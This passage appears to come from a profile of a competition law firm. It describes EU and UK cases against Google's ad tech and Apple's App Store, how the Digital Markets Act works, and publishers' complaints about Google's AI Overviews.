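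In September 2026, however, the American judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed". She had found in April 2025 that Google illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, although she rejected the government's claim about advertisers' tools. According to *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026), her remedy instead requires Google to connect its ad server and exchange to Prebid, the main header-bidding software, and to let publishers take their data to rival ad servers. Google must also drop the 2019 pricing rule and may not bring back last look.

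Her order deals with much of the conduct that Geradin and Katsifis had criticised but leaves Google on every side of the sale. The main argument for a break-up is that Google would otherwise still have a reason to favour AdX, and outsiders would have to catch it doing so in auctions that last a fraction of a second. The argument against is that Google has built the products into one another, so separating them could take years and disrupt the publishers who depend on them. Google can also cite the American order to the Commission as a practical example, and if the order works, a forced sale in Europe will be difficult to justify.

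Geradin's prediction had not yet come true in September 2026, when Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* reported that the Commission had still not decided on a break-up a year after the fine.

### Damages claims over ad tech

Publishers that sue Google in EU national courts can rely on the Commission's decision as binding proof that the conduct took place and was illegal. They still have to show that the conduct cost them money, and how much.

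Geradin Partners and the Dutch firm Stek had already sued Google in Amsterdam in February 2024, claiming €2.1 billion for publishers from 17 countries. Claims Journal (2024) reported that there were 32 media groups, including Axel Springer and Schibsted, while Geradin mentioned 34 publishers in Stek's announcement. Search Engine Land reported that Google called the lawsuit "speculative and opportunistic".

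The British claim is an opt-out action, in which one representative sues for the whole class. The Competition Appeal Tribunal must first certify the claim by checking that the members' cases raise common questions and that the representative is fit to act for them. Certification does not mean that the claim is likely to win. If it does win, the tribunal can award one sum for the whole class without calculating each member's loss, and members then claim their shares. This makes it possible to sue over losses too small for one business to pursue alone. But most members have little say in a case run by lawyers and paid for by a funder, so the tribunal must also approve any settlement.

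The class in the ad tech action covers British publishers that earned revenue from online display ads between 1 January 2014 and 30 November 2022. The claim is for £13.6 billion, and Geradin Partners shares the work with Hausfeld and Humphries Kerstetter, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Publishers' case against Google to go to trial*. The tribunal certified the claim in June 2024, and in March 2025 the parties were preparing for a trial in 2026. The Commission opened its case after the UK had left the EU system, so its decision does not bind the tribunal, and the publishers have to prove the abuse as well as their losses. Chambers credits Geradin with notable work on opt-out actions against technology companies.

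Other lawyers have already won damages from Google over ad tech. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered the company to pay about €107 million to Prisma Media, Le Figaro and Les Echos Le Parisien, according to their law firm Orrick's *Three French Publishers Secure Damages from Google in Anticompetitive Adtech Case* (2026). That month more than 20 other publishers filed a second Amsterdam claim, for over €640 million, according to Crofts's *Google targeted in new Dutch damage claim over adtech markets* (2026).

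Geradin Partners also advised Idealo, a German price-comparison site that won a larger award against Google, €465 million, in a Berlin court in November 2025, according to Euronext's *Google rivals line seeking damages after record $1 billion fine*. The case was not about ad tech. Thomas Höppner, the partner quoted on the case, had joined the firm only two months earlier, so the firm can claim little credit for the years of litigation before the award.

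### Apple's App Store

For most of the App Store's history, developers could distribute iPhone apps only through Apple's store. Apps that sold digital content or subscriptions had to take payment through Apple's system, and Apple's standard commission was 30%. The rate was 15% for subscriptions after the first year and, later, for small developers. Apple also banned apps from telling users about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere, a practice known as steering.

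Suppose a dating app subscription costs €20 a month, of which Apple takes €6 and the developer receives €14. If the developer sold the same subscription on its website for €16 and paid 3% for card processing, it would keep €15.52. The subscriber would save €4 and the developer would earn €1.52 more, but the developer could not mention the offer in the app.

Apple argues that it built the store, the programming tools and a large base of customers willing to pay, and that the commission covers all of this as well as payment processing. It says that reviewing apps and processing payments itself protects users from fraud and malicious software. It also points out that most apps pay no commission. These are serious arguments for charging something, but they are weaker as a defence of the steering ban, since a user who knows about a lower price elsewhere can still choose Apple's payment system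 for its security.

On The Platform Law Blog, Geradin described the App Store as a monopoly that developers were trying to force open through new laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea. Apple has rivals if Android phones and games consoles compete for the same spending, but none that matter to a developer who cannot do without iPhone users. In *Epic Games v Apple*, an American case brought by the maker of the game *Fortnite*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could not conclude in September 2021 that Apple was a monopolist. However, she used a Californian law on unfair competition to order Apple to stop banning links to other ways to pay.

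### The Dutch case on dating apps

A few weeks earlier, in August 2021, the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, had reached the opposite conclusion on market power after a two-year investigation. It looked only at dating apps. People want to meet both iPhone and Android users, so a dating service cannot simply leave the iPhone. The ACM found that Apple had abused a dominant position by making these apps use its payment system and stopping them from mentioning other ways to pay. It ordered Apple to change the terms or pay €5 million a week, up to €50 million.

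Apple first responded in early 2022 by letting Dutch dating apps use other payment systems but charging them a 27% commission. It also required developers to make a separate version of the app for the Netherlands. On the €20 subscription, Apple would now take €5.40, and card processing at 3% would cost 60 cents. The developer would again pay €6 and receive €14, and would also have to pay for a second app. Geradin called Apple's conduct a "constructive refusal to comply with the law", and in another post asked whether the company was a threat to the rule of law. The figures support his first point, since no developer had a financial reason to switch. But Apple had always said that payment handling was only a small part of what the commission covered, and a discount of three percentage points was consistent with that.

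The Coalition for App Fairness and Tinder's owner, Match Group, both clients of the firm in 2024, had an interest in the outcome of the Dutch case. This does not show that either was a client in 2021 or that Geradin acted in the case.

The penalties reached the €50 million limit in the spring of 2022. That June the ACM accepted revised terms. Apple continued to challenge the original decision, but in June 2025 the District Court of Rotterdam upheld both the finding of abuse and the penalties. Apple said it would appeal.

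Other authorities and claimants have since won larger cases over the same rules. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for stopping music-streaming apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal decided *Kent v Apple*, an opt-out action for British iPhone and iPad users in which Hausfeld acted for the class. The tribunal held that Apple's commission was excessive and took 17.5% as a fair rate for app purchases. The claimants put the damages at up to £1.5 billion, and Apple said it would appeal.

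Two Dutch foundations are also suing Apple over its commission, on behalf of consumers and businesses that bought apps in the Dutch App Store. Apple argued that the Amsterdam court could hear claims only for users in Amsterdam. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026). The Court treated the Dutch App Store as a virtual space covering the whole country, so one Dutch court can hear the claims of all its users. The ruling left the Dutch court to decide whether Apple's commission is illegal.

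## Positions on the Digital Markets Act and AI services

In the ad tech and App Store cases, authorities stepped in years after the conduct began. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU published in October 2022, instead sets duties for the largest platforms in advance. Geradin supported this approach while legislators were negotiating the DMA, though he had doubts about parts of its design. Two of his partners have since discussed how it applies to AI services.

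### How the DMA works

The DMA covers ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and marketplaces such as app stores. A company has duties under it only if the European Commission designates the company as a gatekeeper, and only for the services named in the designation decision.

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers the same service in at least three member states and had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

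The company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a service that misses the thresholds if an investigation shows that businesses depend on it. In 2024, Apple and Microsoft successfully contested the presumption for iMessage and Bing, which had passed the thresholds, and the Commission designated the iPad's operating system although it had too few users. By February 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 24 services between them, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025).

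A gatekeeper has six months to comply. It must let app developers tell customers, free of charge, about offers elsewhere. It may not rank its own services above rivals' (self-preferencing), and it must give businesses access to its app store, search engine or social network on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If a duty is open to dispute, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, which sets out in detail what the gatekeeper must do. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach.

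For a complainant, the main differences from an abuse case are these:

| | Abuse of dominance | DMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Any dominant company | Designated gatekeepers, for the services named |
| What the Commission must prove | The market, the company's dominance and the abuse | That the gatekeeper has not carried out a duty |
| The company's defence | Objective justification, or benefits that outweigh the harm | That it complies, with narrow exceptions such as public security |
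| If the Commission does not act | It must give reasons for rejecting a complaint, and the complainant can go to court | It has no duty to follow up the information it receives |

Under the Digital Markets Act, an app developer no longer has to show that Apple is dominant, which the American judge in *Epic Games v Apple* could not conclude after a full trial. However, the developer loses the right to make the Commission explain itself, though it can still sue the gatekeeper in a national court.

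### Geradin's support and his doubts

In a 2021 post, Geradin called the Digital Markets Act's aims of fairness and contestability (rivals' realistic ability to challenge an established platform) "more desirable than ever". In *The DMA should stay true to its principles, or it could fail* (November 2021), he argued for special duties because a small number of large platforms had become important gateways between businesses and their customers. The platforms' size mattered to his argument only so far as it produced dependence.

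The thresholds measure dependence indirectly. Many people use Bing, but few businesses would lose most of their customers without it. In early 2022, while the DMA was still being negotiated, Geradin said that its process for designating gatekeepers needed improvement. Critics of the whole law have also attacked designation. Truth on the Market's *Gatekeeping, the DMA, and the Future of Competition Regulation* (2023) argued that neither the law nor the Commission's first designations explained, in economic terms, what makes a company a gatekeeper. The 2024 decisions partly answer both criticisms, since the Commission looked beyond the thresholds both when designating services and when declining to. But it did so case by case, which gives companies less certainty than a fixed threshold.

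On the day the DMA was published, Geradin called it "a remarkable instrument" and noted that legislators had made the Commission's proposal stricter, which rarely happens. He credited its quick adoption to the quality of the proposal, the support of France and Germany, and Andreas Schwab, who led the work in the European Parliament. Most of what he wrote, though, was about what could go wrong. National authorities share the enforcement of competition law, but the DMA leaves enforcement to the Commission. He questioned whether the Commission would have enough staff and money, and wrote that if it did not, frustrated businesses might turn to national courts. He also wrote that the law followed "a relatively rigid model" that took too little account of differences between gatekeepers' businesses, and that reasonable people could disagree about what some of the duties meant.

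A gatekeeper's lawyer could have made these last two objections, but Geradin's firm acts against gatekeepers. Chambers lists the firm's work for Match Group in a complaint accusing Apple of abuse of dominance. Match and other app developers stood to gain directly from the DMA's rule allowing them to tell customers about cheaper offers.

### Apple and the charge of constructive refusal

Before the DMA applied to any company, Geradin used the title of a post to call Apple's response to the Dutch order on dating apps a "constructive refusal to comply with the law" and to ask whether it was "a harbinger of things to come".

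In March 2024, the month the DMA's duties took effect, the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's limits on steering. In April 2025 it found that Apple had broken the steering rule and fined the company €500 million. According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Commission Finds Apple in Violation of DMA* (2025), this was the first non-compliance decision the Commission published under the DMA. The Commission fined Meta €200 million at the same time for its "consent or pay" model, under which Facebook and Instagram users had to accept the combining of their personal data for advertising or pay for a subscription. In July 2026 the Commission also fined Google under the DMA.

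As Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* points out, the fines on Apple and Meta came 13 months after the investigations opened. The ad tech case took more than four years to reach a fine. That supports the argument for setting rules in advance, but a quick decision does not guarantee quick compliance. A year after the fines, the Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* (2026) rated Apple's revised terms a failure. The association wrote that Apple now allowed links to outside offers, but showed users a warning designed to put them off and had repackaged its charges as three new fees. The association was a client of Geradin Partners in 2024 and campaigns for Apple's critics, so it assessed the terms as an opponent of Apple.

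The size of the fees matters more than what Apple calls them. In the earlier example of a €20 dating subscription, the developer keeps €14 after Apple's commission, or €15.52 if it sells the subscription on its own website for €16. A fee of more than €1.52 on the website sale, or 9.5% of the price, would leave the developer with less than it gets from the App Store, so it would have no financial reason to use a link that Apple formally permits.

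The Commission criticised Apple's terms for rival app stores on grounds close to what Geradin meant by constructive refusal. In a preliminary view quoted in OSnews' *European Commission*, it objected that developers had to accept a new fee to use other channels, that the eligibility requirements were too strict, and that Apple made installation burdensome and confusing for users.

The charge does not describe everything Apple has done. On the day it fined Apple €500 million, the Commission closed another investigation, into browser choice on iPhones, after Apple changed its design. Geradin's remark about unclear duties also weakens the charge. If reasonable people can disagree about what a duty requires, a company may choose the cheapest plausible reading without refusing to obey. This defence works better for a first attempt at compliance than for terms that a company revises after losing.

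### Innovation, security and privacy

Apple argues that the DMA harms the people it should help. In a September 2025 statement quoted in TidBITS's *Apple’s DMA Criticism Highlights Tech-Government Power Struggle* (2025), it said that the DMA was exposing EU users to new risks and disrupting how its products work together, and that these users would fall further behind as new technology came out. Wolters Kluwer's *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop* describes Apple making the same case to the Commission and developers, telling them that it wanted to keep innovating from a trusted app store and operating system while guarding against privacy and security risks.

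Opening part of a phone to outsiders takes engineering work, and a feature that must work with rivals' products from the first day may arrive later. But Apple decides when to launch, so a delay in Europe does not by itself show that the law made the feature impossible. In June 2026 the Commission rejected claims that the DMA had stopped Apple from launching the AI version of its assistant Siri. MLex (2026) reported that a Commission official said Apple had "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday", which would have kept rival assistants off the iPhone in the meantime.

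Security is a weak justification for limits on steering, since a link to a website doesn't give anyone access to the phone's operating system. It is a much stronger objection to making a gatekeeper let outside software control the device, as the Commission has asked Google to do.

### AI assistants and chatbots

Geradin wrote these posts on the DMA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are not evidence of his views on chatbots. Two of his partners have since commented, each in his own name.

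In December 2025, after a group of EU regulators published a paper on AI and the DMA, Thomas Höppner wrote on LinkedIn that it "rightly identifies" two areas where the DMA can help, according to PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers' AI advantages in data and infrastructure access*. The regulators warned that a gatekeeper that builds AI into its existing products can leave rivals without a good way to reach users, and that it can train its models on data about users' behaviour that nobody else has. Höppner's argument concerns AI run by companies that are already gatekeepers, so it does not depend on bringing ChatGPT under the DMA.

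Android phones illustrate the first danger. A user who asks an assistant to text a friend expects it to wake when she speaks, see which conversation is open and send the message. Google's Gemini can do this only because it has access to other parts of the phone, so a rival without that access cannot. The DMA already requires gatekeepers to let rivals use the same operating system features that their own services use.

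In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this duty requires of Google, and gave itself six months to finish (AFP, *EU to show Google how to open up to rival AI services*, 2026). *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the April draft and calls it well targeted. Under the draft, Google would have to share the means of calling up an assistant, the information the assistant bases its answers on, the ability to act within the phone, and the phone's built-in AI resources. The Commission adopted its decision in July 2026.

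Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, argued against these proceedings, which also cover the sharing of Google's search data, on security grounds. The more an assistant can read and do on a phone, the more damage a dishonest or badly secured one can cause. This objection is serious, but Google's own assistant has the same powers, so the objection supports strict checks on who gets access more than it supports reserving access for Google. The Commission official quoted by MLex said the search data would go only to "reputable search engines" and promised contracts to stop recipients from reconstructing people's search histories, although penalties under a contract would not undo a leak.

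Specification also partly addresses Geradin's 2022 complaint that the duties were unclear, because Google now has instructions for one product. But it makes the rules more detailed, which may not help with his other complaint, that the law is too rigid.

Whether the DMA should cover chatbots in their own right is a separate question. WilmerHale's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that "artificial intelligence" is not on the list of core platform services and that the EU legislature would have to add it. "Virtual assistant" is on the list and might cover some chatbots. Hirst's *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar* (2026) reports that the Commission, in its April 2026 review of the DMA, considered adjusting the rules to cover chatbots and adding duties designed for them. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) opposes listing AI, arguing that it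 is a collection of different technologies and uses, and that treating it as one service would confuse enforcement and discourage innovation. That is a good argument against listing "AI", but it is weaker against listing chatbots, which are a recognisable product.

### AI Overviews and publishers' content

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search links. AI Mode, also in Google Search, answers questions in a conversation. Google can use a newspaper's articles to train the model behind either feature. It can also use them for grounding, which means fetching current articles when someone asks a question and basing the answer on them.

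Stijn Huijts, the former CMA lawyer who helps lead the firm's Amsterdam office, discussed the problem in slides for a talk in Copenhagen, *Google v. the News* (2025). Publishers once let Google show extracts because readers clicked through to their sites and saw advertisements. Fewer readers click if the answer is already on Google's page. Publishers can refuse to let Google train on their articles, but Huijts cited reports that Google still used articles from publishers who had refused in its AI Overviews. He wrote that publishers could prevent this only by leaving Google Search altogether.

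Google disputes that publishers have no control. In Digiday's *Generative AI, not ad tech, is the new antitrust battleground for Google*, a spokesperson said that publishers can block its crawler or use snippet settings to limit how their content appears in AI Overviews. Huijts's phrase "only way" is therefore slightly too strong. But the snippet settings also limit the preview text under an ordinary link, which makes readers less likely to click on it. A publisher cannot use them to refuse the AI answer and keep its normal search result intact.

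Estimates of the lost traffic vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Huijts's slides quote the *Daily Mail*, which told the CMA that its click-through rate on desktop fell from 25% to 3% when an AI Overview appeared. The European Publishers Council's *Executive Summary* (2026) cites independent studies that found declines of over 30% for affected searches, and puts AI Overviews on more than 40% of searches for information. If those two figures held for all of a publisher's search traffic, it would lose about 12% of those visits, or about 35% at the *Daily Mail*'s rate. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reported trade associations' claims of losses of up to 25%. Most of these figures come from publishers or their associations. Google says that it sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day and that AI features lead people to ask more questions,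 but that total does not show whether news sites get fewer clicks than before.

Huijts did not commit himself to one legal answer. He wrote that "the jury is still out" and listed the options:

- Copyright law, perhaps with amendments.
- Article 102, on the ground that Google imposes unfair terms on publishers.
- Article 102, on the ground that Google uses its power in search to win the market for AI answers.
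- The DMA's ban on self-preferencing, or its duty to give businesses fair access to a search engine.

Although the dispute is about copying, the French case in Geradin's slides shows why copyright may not be enough to protect publishers. In 2019 the EU gave press publishers the right to charge for the reuse of their articles. Google then told French publishers that it would stop showing extracts unless they let it do so for free, and many agreed because they needed the visibility. The French competition authority intervened in April 2020, considering that Google may have imposed unfair terms. A right to refuse is of little use to publishers that depend on Google for visibility, and the European Publishers Council's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same argument about AI Overviews.

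Under the DMA's fair-access duty, the Commission would not have to prove dominance. It would still have to show that a newspaper is a business user of Google Search and that "access" to the search engine includes what Google does with the newspaper's articles, and neither is obvious.

On 9 December 2025 the Commission chose to investigate Google under Article 102. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI, which YouTube's rules forbid rival developers to do. An abuse investigation has no deadline, so publishers may wait years for a result, as they did in the ad tech case. Hirst reported in April 2026 that officials enforcing the DMA were also discussing AI Overviews with Google.

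Höppner wrote in the same LinkedIn post that AI Overviews had "painfully illustrated" the danger to publishers' traffic, and he took a firmer position than Huijts. When Google announced a commercial programme that week with publishers including *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and *El País*, he responded that authorities should scrutinise "preferred [foreclosure] partnerships", which may shut out publishers without a deal. The programme shows that Google will pay some publishers for AI projects, but it does not give the others a way to refuse.

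In June 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance, the campaign group Foxglove and the Movement for an Open Web complained to the Commission, alleging breaches of both competition law and the DMA. Lawyers from another firm wrote in The Sling that they represent these complainants. The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint on 10 February 2026. It wants publishers to have real control over the use of their content for AI, information about that use, and fair payment. It also argues that applying the same terms to everyone does not make Google's terms fair.

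Geradin Partners prepared the European Publishers Council's ad tech complaint in 2022. That does not show that the firm is also acting on the AI complaint, and the council did not name a law firm in its announcement or summary of that complaint. The statements by Höppner and Huijts do not show Geradin's own views on payment or an opt-out.

Five French publisher groups lodged the third complaint in October 2026, three months after Google launched AI Overviews in France. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups' public statement gave no traffic figures. The groups say they have sent the Commission evidence gathered from French publishers since the launch.
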